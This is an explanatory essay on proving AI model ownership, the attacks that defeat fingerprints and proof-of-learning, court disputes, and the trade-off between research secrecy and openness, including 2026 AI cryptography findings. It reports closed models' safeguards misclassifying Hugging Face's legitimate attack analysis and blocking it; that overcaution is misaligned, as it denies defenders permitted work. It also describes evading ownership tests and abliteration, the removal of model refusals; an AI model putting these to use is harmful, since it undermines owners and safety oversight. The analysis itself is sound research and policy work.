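Both companies have published their models' weights, so outsiders can check the claim with a better test, Zhu and colleagues' second, which can compare models of different designs. If Huawei upcycled Qwen, individual units in Pangu's experts should match units in Qwen's layers far more often than by chance, unless the further training was long enough to erase the match. A clear match would be strong evidence of shared weights, but the lack of one would be harder to interpret because Huawei says it trained Pangu on 13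 trillion tokens, about 17 times the further training that turned Llama 2 into Llemma.

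## How proofs of ownership fail and what a sound one needs

Pangu's weights are public, but a thief who sells access to a stolen model can keep its weights private and interfere with the owner's test. An accuser can also cheat by designing a test that flags an innocent developer's model as a copy.

### How a thief escapes detection

In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) attacked ten methods of proving ownership of a model from its answers. Eight plant a mark in the model, and the other two search for odd strings of text that already draw a distinctive answer from it. One of the ten was the lead author's earlier method, which uses uncommon but sensible answers.

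In these tests, the thief has the weights of a marked model and runs it for paying customers. The thief knows how the marking method works but not which questions the owner will ask, and has no other model of the same quality. A thief with such a model could use it to reword every answer, but would have little reason to steal. The researchers tested Llama and Qwen models with roughly one to eight billion weights, marked with 16 or 128 secret questions. They found four weaknesses, and some methods had several of them.

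| Weakness | Methods affected | Why it helps the thief |
|---|---|---|
| The owner looks for an exact answer | 7 of 10 | A slightly different answer fails the test |
| The model is unusually sure of the secret answer | 5 of 10 | The certainty gives the secret answer away |
| The questions look unlike anything a customer would write | 4 of 10 | The service can refuse to answer them |
| The marked answers share statistical habits | 3 of 10 | The habits also appear in ordinary answers, where the thief can learn them |

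In the paper's summary of results, every ownership question failed for eight of the ten methods. The ninth method teaches the model invented facts about novels, and 94 per cent of its questions failed. The tenth biases the model's choice of words on one subject, such as health, and 65 per cent of its tests failed.

The attacks did little harm to the models' quality, which the researchers measured by average score on tests of instruction-following, maths, science and trivia. Refusing strange questions barely lowered the score, and most of the other attacks lowered it by less than a tenth.

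These success rates depend partly on how strictly the owner checks the answers. The summary gives a failure rate of 100 per cent for Chain & Hash, the method of Russinovich, Cai and Salem, but the rate was 95 per cent when the owner accepted the secret word anywhere in the answer. When the owner could ask each question about the invented novels in four different wordings, about 95 per cent of the questions failed on a Qwen model, but only about 70 per cent on a Llama model.

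The owner can still have good evidence if 95 per cent of the test questions fail. The Chain & Hash test used 128 questions, so about six would still have worked. If an unrelated model has a 0.1 per cent chance of matching each answer, the chance that it matches six or more is about 1 in 200 million. Accepting the word anywhere in the answer makes accidental matches more likely, but even at 1 per cent per question the chance is only about 1 in 500. However, the owner would have to ask all 128 questions without the thief blocking them, and the test would provide no evidence of ownership if every question failed.

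Many of these marks survived fine-tuning in their designers' tests, but people who fine-tune a model are usually training it for another task, not trying to hide anything. The link between a secret question and its answer often survives because nothing in the new examples conflicts with it. A thief who controls the service can leave that link in the weights and change only the outputs the owner sees. Strengthening the mark may even help the thief, because a model that has learned an answer firmly enough to keep it through fine-tuning also gives that answer a conspicuously high probability. Answers with lower probability are less conspicuous, but Nasery and colleagues point out that fine-tuning erases them more easily.

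They recommend questions that look like ordinary requests, answers that do not stand out in the model's probabilities, checks that do not depend on exact wording, and independent marks. Newer methods follow some of this advice. *Construction-Driven Injection* (2026) allows for a thief who filters out odd questions, but its test still checks whether the answer begins with a particular phrase, which is the easiest kind of check to defeat. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) pieces together the owner's identity from many imperfect answers, so it does not depend on any single one. It reports success against fine-tuning, compression, merging with other models and altered questions, but none of these involves a thief who edits the answers.

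*The Shape of Ownership* (2026) relies even less on exact wording. The owner trains the model to organise its answers on one subject in a private set of patterns, then later looks for those patterns in the model's answers to ordinary questions. The method assumes that the thief cannot interfere with verification, but a thief who rewrites the answers before the owner sees them might be able to.

### How an accuser can claim somebody else's model

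Suppose an unrelated model has a 0.1 per cent chance of giving each of ten secret answers. Its chance of giving all ten is one in 10^30, but this calculation assumes that the owner chose the questions and answers without knowing how the suspect model would respond. A dishonest accuser can put thousands of odd questions to the suspect model, keep ten that got unusual answers, train their own model to give the same answers, and present the ten questions as an old watermark. The suspect model is then certain to match, so the one in 10^30 figure does not apply.

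A dated commitment prevents this trick. The owner calculates a hash of the model, the questions and the answers, and has a trusted service record the date. The hash keeps the questions secret but exposes any later change to them. Liu, Zhang and colleagues knew of no existing model with such a record when they wrote *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (2023).

They also showed that a date is not enough to prove ownership. In their experiments, the accuser registers the questions before the suspect model exists, without knowing anything about it. The questions are pictures with small alterations that tend to fool image classifiers in general, rather than a secret that only one model has learned. Classifiers that other people train later make the same mistakes, and so appear to be copies.

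Liu and colleagues tried this against four watermarks and two fingerprints, using 100 pictures each time. For five of the six methods, independent classifiers gave between 69 and 100 per cent of the registered answers on two standard image collections. Amazon's commercial face-analysis service, Rekognition, gave 68 per cent. The sixth method, which uses a different score, also wrongly identified the independent models as copies. Preparing the pictures took less than 20 minutes on one chip, excluding the time to train a few helper models. The attack could work even when the accuser's model was clearly worse than the suspect's.

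The experiments covered only image classifiers, and the accuser had data similar to the suspect's training data. False claims may be harder to make against a language model trained on private text. *FIT-Print* (2025) found three fingerprint tests vulnerable to false claims and proposed fingerprints aimed at a specific target. According to *SELF* (2025), targeted questions make false claims harder, but some can still work on unrelated models.

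### Training records as evidence

An owner could also try to prove that they did the training. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed a way to do this. During training, the owner saves the weights at regular intervals and records which examples the program used at each step, along with the settings. In a dispute, a verifier checks that the first set of weights looks random, picks some of the intervals and repeats the training for them. The verifier accepts an interval if

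distance between the repeated weights and the recorded weights < δ

The tolerance δ allows for rounding differences between honest runs. To save work, the verifier checks only the intervals in which the weights changed most. A thief has the final weights but not the earlier ones, and Jia and colleagues argued that working backwards to recover them would take at least as much computation as training the model.

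Within months, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021) reported in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* that training records could be forged with less computation than honest training. A forger can invent a training history that stays within the verifier's tolerance without recovering the real one.

Fang, Jia and colleagues, who included several of the method's inventors, tested earlier attacks in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022). They could not get one to work, and found that a verifier could block another by checking shorter intervals. But they then developed forgeries that worked under many different settings and needed a fraction of the computation. These exploited the tolerance, δ, and the verifier's predictable choice of intervals. A small δ makes the verifier reject honest owners, while a large one makes forgery easier. They concluded that nobody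 could choose a provably safe δ without a better theory of how training works.

One remedy is to make the owner commit to the order of the training data in advance, which limits what a forger can make up. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) combines this with checks of what the model has memorized, and says the combination defeats all published attacks that work at scale. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) says the researchers tested this defence only against individual attacks, not combinations of them.

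Storage is another obstacle. Saving a two-terabyte model 1,000 times during training takes up two petabytes, and thieves would want the later copies almost as much as the finished model. *PoTS* (2025) calls proof-of-learning impractical for large language models and proposes that an independent auditor check individual steps during training. Each check is three times faster than the training step, but the developer has to give the auditor access from the start.

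*Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) finds that no method is ready for leading models. According to the paper, proof-of-learning is too easy to forge, and mathematical proofs of training take too much computation. Exactly repeatable training has worked for models with about a billion weights, and protected hardware has been used to verify the training of small models and some fine-tuning.

A reliable training record can show who trained the original model, but as Liu and colleagues note, it does not help if the thief has changed the stolen copy slightly. The owner would still need to compare the two models' weights to connect the suspect model to the original.

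### A procedure for settling disputes

Each of these failures has a remedy, and a sound procedure combines them.

A sound proof of ownership needs a dated commitment. Before release, the owner registers a hash of the model, the planned test and the owner's name. Fixing the test in advance stops an accuser from choosing questions to fit the suspect model. The dated record also helps to show who had the model first, which matching weights cannot do. If the owner waits until release, an insider could steal the finished model and register it first, so a careful owner also registers some intermediate versions during training.

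The register has to show all of an owner's commitments. Otherwise an accuser could file 1,000 different sets of questions and reveal only the one that happens to match. If each set has a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching an innocent model, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one will.

Liu and colleagues suggest that a neutral judge choose and hold the secret test questions, so that an accuser cannot register ones that fool every model. For a watermark, the judge must do this before the owner releases the model, even though most models never cause a dispute, but for many fingerprints the judge can wait until somebody makes a claim. Chain & Hash is a partial substitute that picks the secret answers with a cryptographic calculation, which limits the owner's freedom to choose convenient ones.

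The neutral party should also send the questions, using ordinary customer accounts and mixing them with ordinary requests, so that the suspect has a harder time recognising the test and changing the answers. But a list of many owners' secret questions would be very useful to thieves, so the neutral party needs good security.

The neutral party puts the same questions to **unrelated models** that cannot be copies. If those models also give the secret answers, the claim fails. This exposes questions that trigger the secret answers in models generally, and it also catches honest mistakes. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) warns that unrelated models may give the same answers to natural questions because they share public knowledge. For tests of what a model has memorized, *EverTracer* (2025) recommends comparison with a reference model trained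 on similar data, since common phrases can look memorized when they are not.

An accuser who files many claims could gradually learn which questions pass the check against the comparison models, so Liu and colleagues propose limiting the number of claims or charging for them. Comparison with a few hundred models also cannot establish a false-positive rate of one in a million. A rate that low has to be based on something random that the accuser did not control, such as answers the neutral party chose at random or the order of a model's units.

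A sound proof needs a stated error rate. Before seeing any result, the neutral party fixes the number of questions, the number of attempts and the score that counts as a match. This prevents an accuser from repeating the test until the suspect model matches, or lowering the required score afterwards.

The threshold for calling a model a copy matters a great deal. For one watermark that Liu and colleagues tested, the best-scoring unrelated model gave 10 per cent of the secret answers and the worst-scoring known copy gave 48 per cent. A threshold near 10 per cent catches nearly all copies but risks false accusations against innocent developers, while one near 48 per cent lowers that risk but misses more copies. With the threshold halfway between the two scores, the false claims succeeded against all six methods. At the strictest threshold, they failed against one method on two of the three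 image collections and against another in one setting. Controlling who picks the questions is therefore still necessary with a stricter threshold. The neutral party should also state how often the test misses real copies, including copies whose hosts tamper with the answers.

**Access to the suspect's weights.** A thief who controls a model's answers can defeat almost any test that relies on them, so the final comparison should use the weights. A suspicious result from the secret questions can justify a court order to obtain them. An independent expert should examine both models, so that neither company sees the other's weights.

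The suspect could hand over a different, innocent model. To detect this, the expert can check whether the submitted weights reproduce a sample of the service's earlier answers. The expert should also use evidence other than planted marks. Liu and colleagues cite research showing that a thief can remove marks like those Uchida and colleagues put into weights, for instance by retraining the model. Matches between individual units, which can be found with Zhu and colleagues' second test, are separate evidence.

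### A court that compared two models

Courts in Beijing have already relied on a comparison of two models' contents. In June 2020, Douyin, the Chinese sister app of TikTok, introduced an effect that turns users' faces into comic characters in real time. Seven weeks later, Yiruike added a very similar effect to its app B612. Douyin's owner sued, saying Yiruike had copied the structure and parameters (essentially the weights) of the model behind Douyin's effect.

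The court had technical experts compare the models. According to a collection of technology cases published by the Beijing authorities (2026), the experts found close matches in the models' structure, their image resolution, and the data in the layers that detect visual patterns. The comic faces also had the same flaws. Yiruike said an outside developer had built its model independently, but could not produce adequate records of the design, training data or adjustments.

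According to the official summary, translated in China IP Law Update's *China’s Supreme People’s Court Releases Typical Cases of Unfair Competition in 2025* (2025), the appeal court considered it "highly probable" that Yiruike had used Douyin's model directly, because Yiruike could have had access to the model, the two companies' models matched, and Yiruike had no evidence that it had developed its own. Yiruike had to pay 1.5 million yuan in damages and 100,000 yuan in costs, about a third of what Douyin's owner had asked for.

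This was a white-box comparison that used no watermark or secret questions. The official accounts include no error rate or comparison with unrelated models. This is a gap because two companies that build the same effect from the same published research may end up with similar designs. According to the Beijing collection, similarity can be legitimate when it comes from public research or lawful improvements. Those origins would explain a matching structure much more easily than matching numbers inside the layers.

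The legal basis also made the case easier to win. National Law Review's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* (2025) reports that on 31 March 2025 the appeal court protected the model under unfair competition law rather than copyright law. The court could therefore rule against Yiruike without establishing how the company had obtained the model.

### Descent is not theft

Even a perfect test would show only that one model descends from another, not that anyone stole it. The suspect may have a licence, or may have started from weights the owner released to everyone. Someone may also have downloaded a leaked model in good faith, as some of Miqu's users may have.

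To prove theft, the owner needs other evidence. Contracts and download records show who was allowed to have the weights and how they could use them. Separately marked copies and access logs can help trace the leak. In a US trade secret case, what the suspect knew about the model's origin also matters. If the owner published the weights, they can usually claim at most a breach of the licence, such as a failure to give credit.

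An innocent developer also benefits from keeping good records. Saved intermediate weights, data lists and test results can show how a model was developed, and their absence counted heavily against Yiruike. Work on proof-of-learning suggests that a determined thief might forge the weights. It would be much harder to fake matching cloud invoices, months of messages between engineers and testimony from the people who did the work.

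## Secrecy and scientific openness

Comparing weights can link a copied model to the original, but it can't show that a competitor trained its own model with a stolen idea. A developer that wants to protect an algorithmic insight therefore has to keep it from leaking, mostly by telling fewer people. That conflicts with the normal scientific practice of publishing methods so that others can check them and build on them.

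### Why ideas are harder to guard than weights

RAND's 2024 study listed 38 routes by which an attacker could get closer to a model's weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept all 38 in their list of routes to insights and added six. Four of the new routes involve watching or listening to people: surveillance from outside a building, surveillance from inside it, reading a screen over someone's shoulder, and elicitation, which means steering a conversation so that someone reveals a secret. The other two are former employees and tampering with training data so that a model later reveals its developer's secrets. Most of these six routes pose little direct threat to weights, which are too large to overhear or read off a screen.

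An insight such as a training recipe may be in the code, in internal documents and in the memories of the people who developed it, and a thief needs only one of these. A developer can keep a model's weights on a few servers, but it can hardly keep the recipe off its researchers' computers. An internal coding assistant that has read the whole codebase can also leak an insight by answering questions from staff who have not read it.

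The 20 experts RAND consulted thought that even amateurs could use several of the routes to theft, including exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees. They worried most about people, such as an employee who says too much at a party or in a conference talk.

### Dividing knowledge among staff

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose compartmentalization as their main defence, which means dividing secrets into groups and giving each person access only to the groups they need. They define five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, using the same five classes of attacker as SL1 to SL5.

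| Level | How the developer divides knowledge | What changes for staff |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | No formal division | Little beyond ordinary computer security |
| ISL2 | Teams share sensitive research only with people who need it | Security training, approved messaging channels and exit procedures for leavers |
| ISL3 | Formal compartments have code names, lists of members and their own confidentiality agreements | No personal devices or removable drives for AI research; limits on copying text and taking screenshots |
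| ISL4 | Encryption separates the compartments | Reviews of publications and social media, strict rules on foreign travel, and remote work only from approved places |
| ISL5 | Nobody belongs to more than one of the top compartments | No remote work on protected insights, tighter travel limits, government-style vetting and possibly housing on site |

If 40 researchers all know the four insights behind a new model, a spy among them can take all four. If the developer splits the researchers into four groups of ten, with one insight each, the spy gets only one. But 600 of the 780 possible pairs of researchers can then no longer discuss their protected work with each other, so a researcher may never hear that another group has already solved their problem. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas.

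The upper levels would also change daily life for staff. At ISL4, they would discuss secrets in soundproofed rooms, report certain personal relationships and go through a check when they leave a secure area. They would need approval before publishing and could find it difficult to attend conferences abroad. The developer might also plant false information to trace leaks, which could mislead honest colleagues. At ISL5, researchers could discuss the most sensitive work only in approved places, so a conversation over lunch might break the rules.

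The experts agreed on the need to divide knowledge and on what ISL1 and ISL2 require. At the higher levels, most accepted that the threat was real and that strong security would have serious drawbacks, but they disagreed about whether the protection was worth it. Only one of the 20 was listed as an expert in AI research, so the study provides little evidence of how the people who would live under these rules would judge them.

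### The case for secrecy

If better methods keep halving the computation needed for a given result about every eight months, a developer whose methods are a year ahead needs only about 35 per cent as much computation as a competitor. A competitor that steals those methods eliminates this advantage at once.

Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, is a prominent advocate of protecting algorithmic secrets. In March 2025 he said that some secrets worth $100 million were only a few lines of code, according to TechRider's *CEO-ul Anthropic susține că spioni din China încearcă să fure „secrete algoritmice”*. He had a commercial interest in saying so, but the figure is plausible, because a method that halves the cost of one $200 million training run saves that much.

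Secrecy can also keep dangerous abilities from spreading. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues single out methods for improving a model after its main training, because a small team can afford to apply them to a model it has downloaded.

The argument against releasing weights is that a developer can't take them back or see how people use them on their own computers. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes how Anthropic banned and reported accounts that had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic could do this partly because it oversees the systems Claude runs on.

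Users can also remove an open-weight model's refusals, a process called abliteration. Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated". Many are probably variants of the same few models, but the number shows how easily people can get an abliterated model.

### The case for openness

In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, signed a letter urging policymakers not to ban open-weight models. They accepted that these models carry "real and distinct risks" but argued that open weights make advanced AI more accessible, let outsiders find and fix flaws, and give defenders tools as good as the attackers'.

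Hugging Face's experience supports the last point. After OpenAI's models broke into its systems, the company tried to use closed models, including Claude Opus and Fable, to study the attack. Their safeguards misclassified this work as an attempted attack and blocked it, so Hugging Face used open-weight models instead, as CBS News reported.

Anthropic did not sign the letter. Days later, Amodei published a post disputing that open weights make it easier to develop safeguards, and wrote that the opposite seemed "at least as likely". The Hugging Face case doesn't settle this, because it involves one defender and doesn't show how much attackers gain from the same models. A developer could instead give trusted defenders a less restricted closed model, as Anthropic did with Mythos. But the developer then decides whom to trust, and a company under attack may not have time to apply for access.

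Both sides have commercial interests. NVIDIA sells chips to people who run open-weight models, while Anthropic sells access to closed ones. Google signed the letter but keeps its leading models closed, so signing it does not commit a company to releasing weights.

Open models also make outside research possible. The researchers who broke ten methods of proving ownership needed models whose weights they could mark and then attack. The test based on the order of training data also required the data itself, so it worked only with developers who had published it. Similarly, researchers found ways to forge proof-of-learning within months because its inventors had published the method. If they had kept it secret, owners might have relied on it for years.

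The argument about power is that if only a few companies and security agencies understand the strongest systems, everyone else has to accept their account of the risks, even when that account justifies giving them more control. Open weights reduce this dependence only partly, because they don't reveal the training data or most of the training methods. Few organisations could afford to repeat the training of a leading model even with full instructions.

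Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no position on which insights developers should share. They point out that methods for improving medical reasoning have very different implications from methods that make weapons of mass destruction easier to develop, so a single rule for all insights would be hard to defend.

### How long secrecy preserves a lead

A secret loses its value when it leaks or when a competitor finds the same thing independently. If both happen at random but steady rates, the average lead is

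average lead in years = 1 ÷ (leaks per year + independent discoveries per year)

Suppose 50 people know a secret, a tenth of them leave for competitors each year, and one in five of those who leave passes it on. That makes one leak a year on average. The table compares this case with perfect secrecy.

| Average time until a competitor finds the insight independently | Average lead with one leak a year | Average lead with no leaks |
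|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.4 months | 3 months |
| 1 year | 6 months | 1 year |
| 5 years | 10 months | 5 years |

Perfect secrecy adds less than three weeks to the lead in the first row and more than four years in the last row. Strict protection therefore makes most sense for insights that competitors are unlikely to discover on their own, but a developer can't easily tell in advance which those are. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that some innovations give an advantage for only weeks, while others might give one for years.

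Compartments reduce leaks through departing staff. Under the same assumptions, a secret known to only ten people leaks once every five years, and the average lead in the middle row rises from six months to ten. But the developer can't erase what leavers remember, and xAI's failed suit against OpenAI shows how hard it is to hold a new employer responsible. Some valuable knowledge is also nearly impossible to trace. For example, a researcher can save a new employer money by steering colleagues away from an experiment that failed at the old company, without describing any secret method.

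Outsiders can discover some insights by looking at the product. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reasoning models, whose basic idea was easy to notice and reproduce. But subtle training tricks may leave no visible sign. The known cases of independent discovery probably make secrecy look less effective than it is, because outsiders can't count the secrets that only one company has found.

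### The cryptography findings of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic had to choose between secrecy and publication when their models found weaknesses in encryption. CyberScoop reported in July that Anthropic had not resolved how people should respond if a model found a flaw in cryptography that protects critical infrastructure. By December the models had produced two sets of findings, which the companies handled differently.

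Anthropic published the first set, four papers on lattices that its unreleased models had helped produce. Lattices are the mathematical structures behind some post-quantum encryption, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers. The company gave drafts to outside cryptographers on 16 November and released the papers on 30 November, according to Eurasia Review's *When AI Makes News Faster Than Science Can Explain It*. The reviewers concluded that the new attack was far too slow to break current standards in practice.

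The secret partly leaked during those two weeks. thezvi recounts in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* that the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Charles Hoskinson, who said he had been briefed, posted a hash of one paper's title. Somebody worked out the title by the next morning. Even if a hash can't be reversed, anyone can hash likely titles until one matches. Adding a long random string to the title before hashing it would have prevented this. Meanwhile, rumours spread that AI had broken RSA, a widely used encryption method.

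Elliot Glazer blamed the panic on Anthropic and the others who had kept the work secret for weeks. In *How to Respond Not if but When*, Knodel (2026) defended careful disclosure and wished that people had waited for the papers instead of speculating. The delay looks unnecessary in hindsight because the attack was impractical, but the reviewers needed some time to establish that.

The second set of findings remains secret. On 2 December the NSA told operators of national security systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. It said that discoveries by AI companies, along with progress in quantum computing, posed a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. The same day, the NSA and two other government bodies said that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen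 defenses*. A US official confirmed that the warning concerned a different discovery from the one Anthropic published, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*.

The two messages can both be true. Spies already collect encrypted data that they can't read, hoping to decrypt it later, so a weakness that nobody can exploit today may still endanger data that has to stay secret for ten years.

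In a joint statement that OpenAI published on 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to the statement, the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had always existed, but they did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards or pose an immediate threat to the public. The companies had reported them to the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, adds that the companies will not publish their methods and plan to move their own systems to post-quantum encryption by mid-2027.

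Outsiders can't tell from this which algorithms are affected or how much computing power an attack would need. The best outside confirmation comes from Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who called the discovery new and valid. But the NSA had briefed his agency, and it is unclear whether British experts checked the mathematics themselves.

Some clues have come out anyway. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the companies have not broken the encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. Defenders can also hardly replace a weak system without drawing attention to it. The day after the NSA's warning, Google and Mozilla announced that they would move away from P-256, a common encryption standard, which may point to the kind of algorithm affected, though they could have had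 other reasons.

There is a good case for keeping the methods secret for now. A replacement already exists, but installing it everywhere will take years, and publishing the methods would help attackers in the meantime. The secrecy has also done harm, because it left other organisations without a strong reason to hurry for months. According to VandeHei, the companies and the government had been discussing the problem privately since summer. The NSA had already been urging other organisations to upgrade because of quantum computers, which limits the harm.

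The safety of a withheld finding also depends on the security of the company that holds it. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China might steal the work. Both companies are reportedly at or just below SL3. A mathematical method may fit on a few pages, so limits on outgoing data would do little to protect it.

### Pausing the research

The government also tried to limit the research itself. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) says the agency wanted any further work confined to a small team coordinating closely with it. A later article, *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026), cites a Reuters report that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused. The NSA was considering whether to require security clearances for sensitive work, restrict what commercial AI users can do and see significant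 findings first.

It is unclear how complete the pause is. VandeHei was unsure whether every company had complied. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) read the joint statement as apparent confirmation that tests were continuing. The statement said that slowing legitimate research "will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries". The companies may have stopped some work and continued the rest.

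The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay within one country or a few AI companies. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument is supported by the fact that two competitors found weaknesses separately within months. A pause would leave fewer new methods for a spy to steal, but defenders would also learn less about which systems are weak. That loss matters more if foreign researchers are close behind, and how close they are is not publicly known.

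### What the compromises leave unverifiable

A developer can publish its safety methods and keep secret the methods that make its models more capable, but many methods improve both safety and capability. Reinforcement learning from human feedback makes models safer and more useful, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that stealing it before publication would have given a competitor a lasting advantage. Outsiders can test a published safety method on open-weight models, but they can't check whether the developer uses it on its own products, how well it works there or which disappointing results the developer left out.

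Supervised access lets outside researchers study a closed model on the developer's machines, in an isolated room or through an interface with a cap on outgoing data. They can run experiments that customers can't, without taking the weights away. But the developer chooses the researchers and can end their access, which may discourage criticism. Other scientists can't repeat the work without the same permission. Researchers must also trust that they are testing the model that customers use. Attestation could help them check this if the signed statement included a hash of the weights and the public service provided a matching one.

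Delayed publication works best with a fixed date. A developer can immediately register a hash of its finding and reveal the finding later, as an owner can with a watermark's secret questions. But until the release, outsiders can't tell whether the finding is correct or whether the delay protects the public or just the developer's lead. With the lattice papers, outsiders could check everything after two weeks. OpenAI and Anthropic have announced no date for releasing their other methods.

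In the meantime, developers can publish part of what they know. The cryptographers who reviewed the lattice papers asked AI companies to share what they had tried, which systems had resisted attack and how much effort they had spent on each. This would help people choose safer systems without giving attackers a working method, although attackers might guess where to look if a well-known system were missing from the list. Eurasia Review suggests short, dated updates that separate what is known from what is still confidential. The European Space Agency did something similar in 2025, when it publicly cut its estimate of an asteroid's chance of hitting Earth from 2.8 to 0.001 per cent within a week.

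A confidential audit gives a few people full access and everyone else only their conclusion. The NSA's reviews of AI models are an extreme example. Defense One (2026) reported in August that the agency had a key role in the government's voluntary testing programme, but the NSA's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part. According to VandeHei, the administration has since rejected or pulled back several models without explaining why it keeps this oversight secret. The public can't check what standard the reviewers used, what the companies withheld from them or whether they treated competitors equally.

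The NSA also has a conflict of interest in cryptography. It both protects American systems and breaks foreign codes, so it may sometimes benefit when a weakness stays secret. A second auditor with no code-breaking role would make a confidential finding easier to trust, but more people could then leak it.
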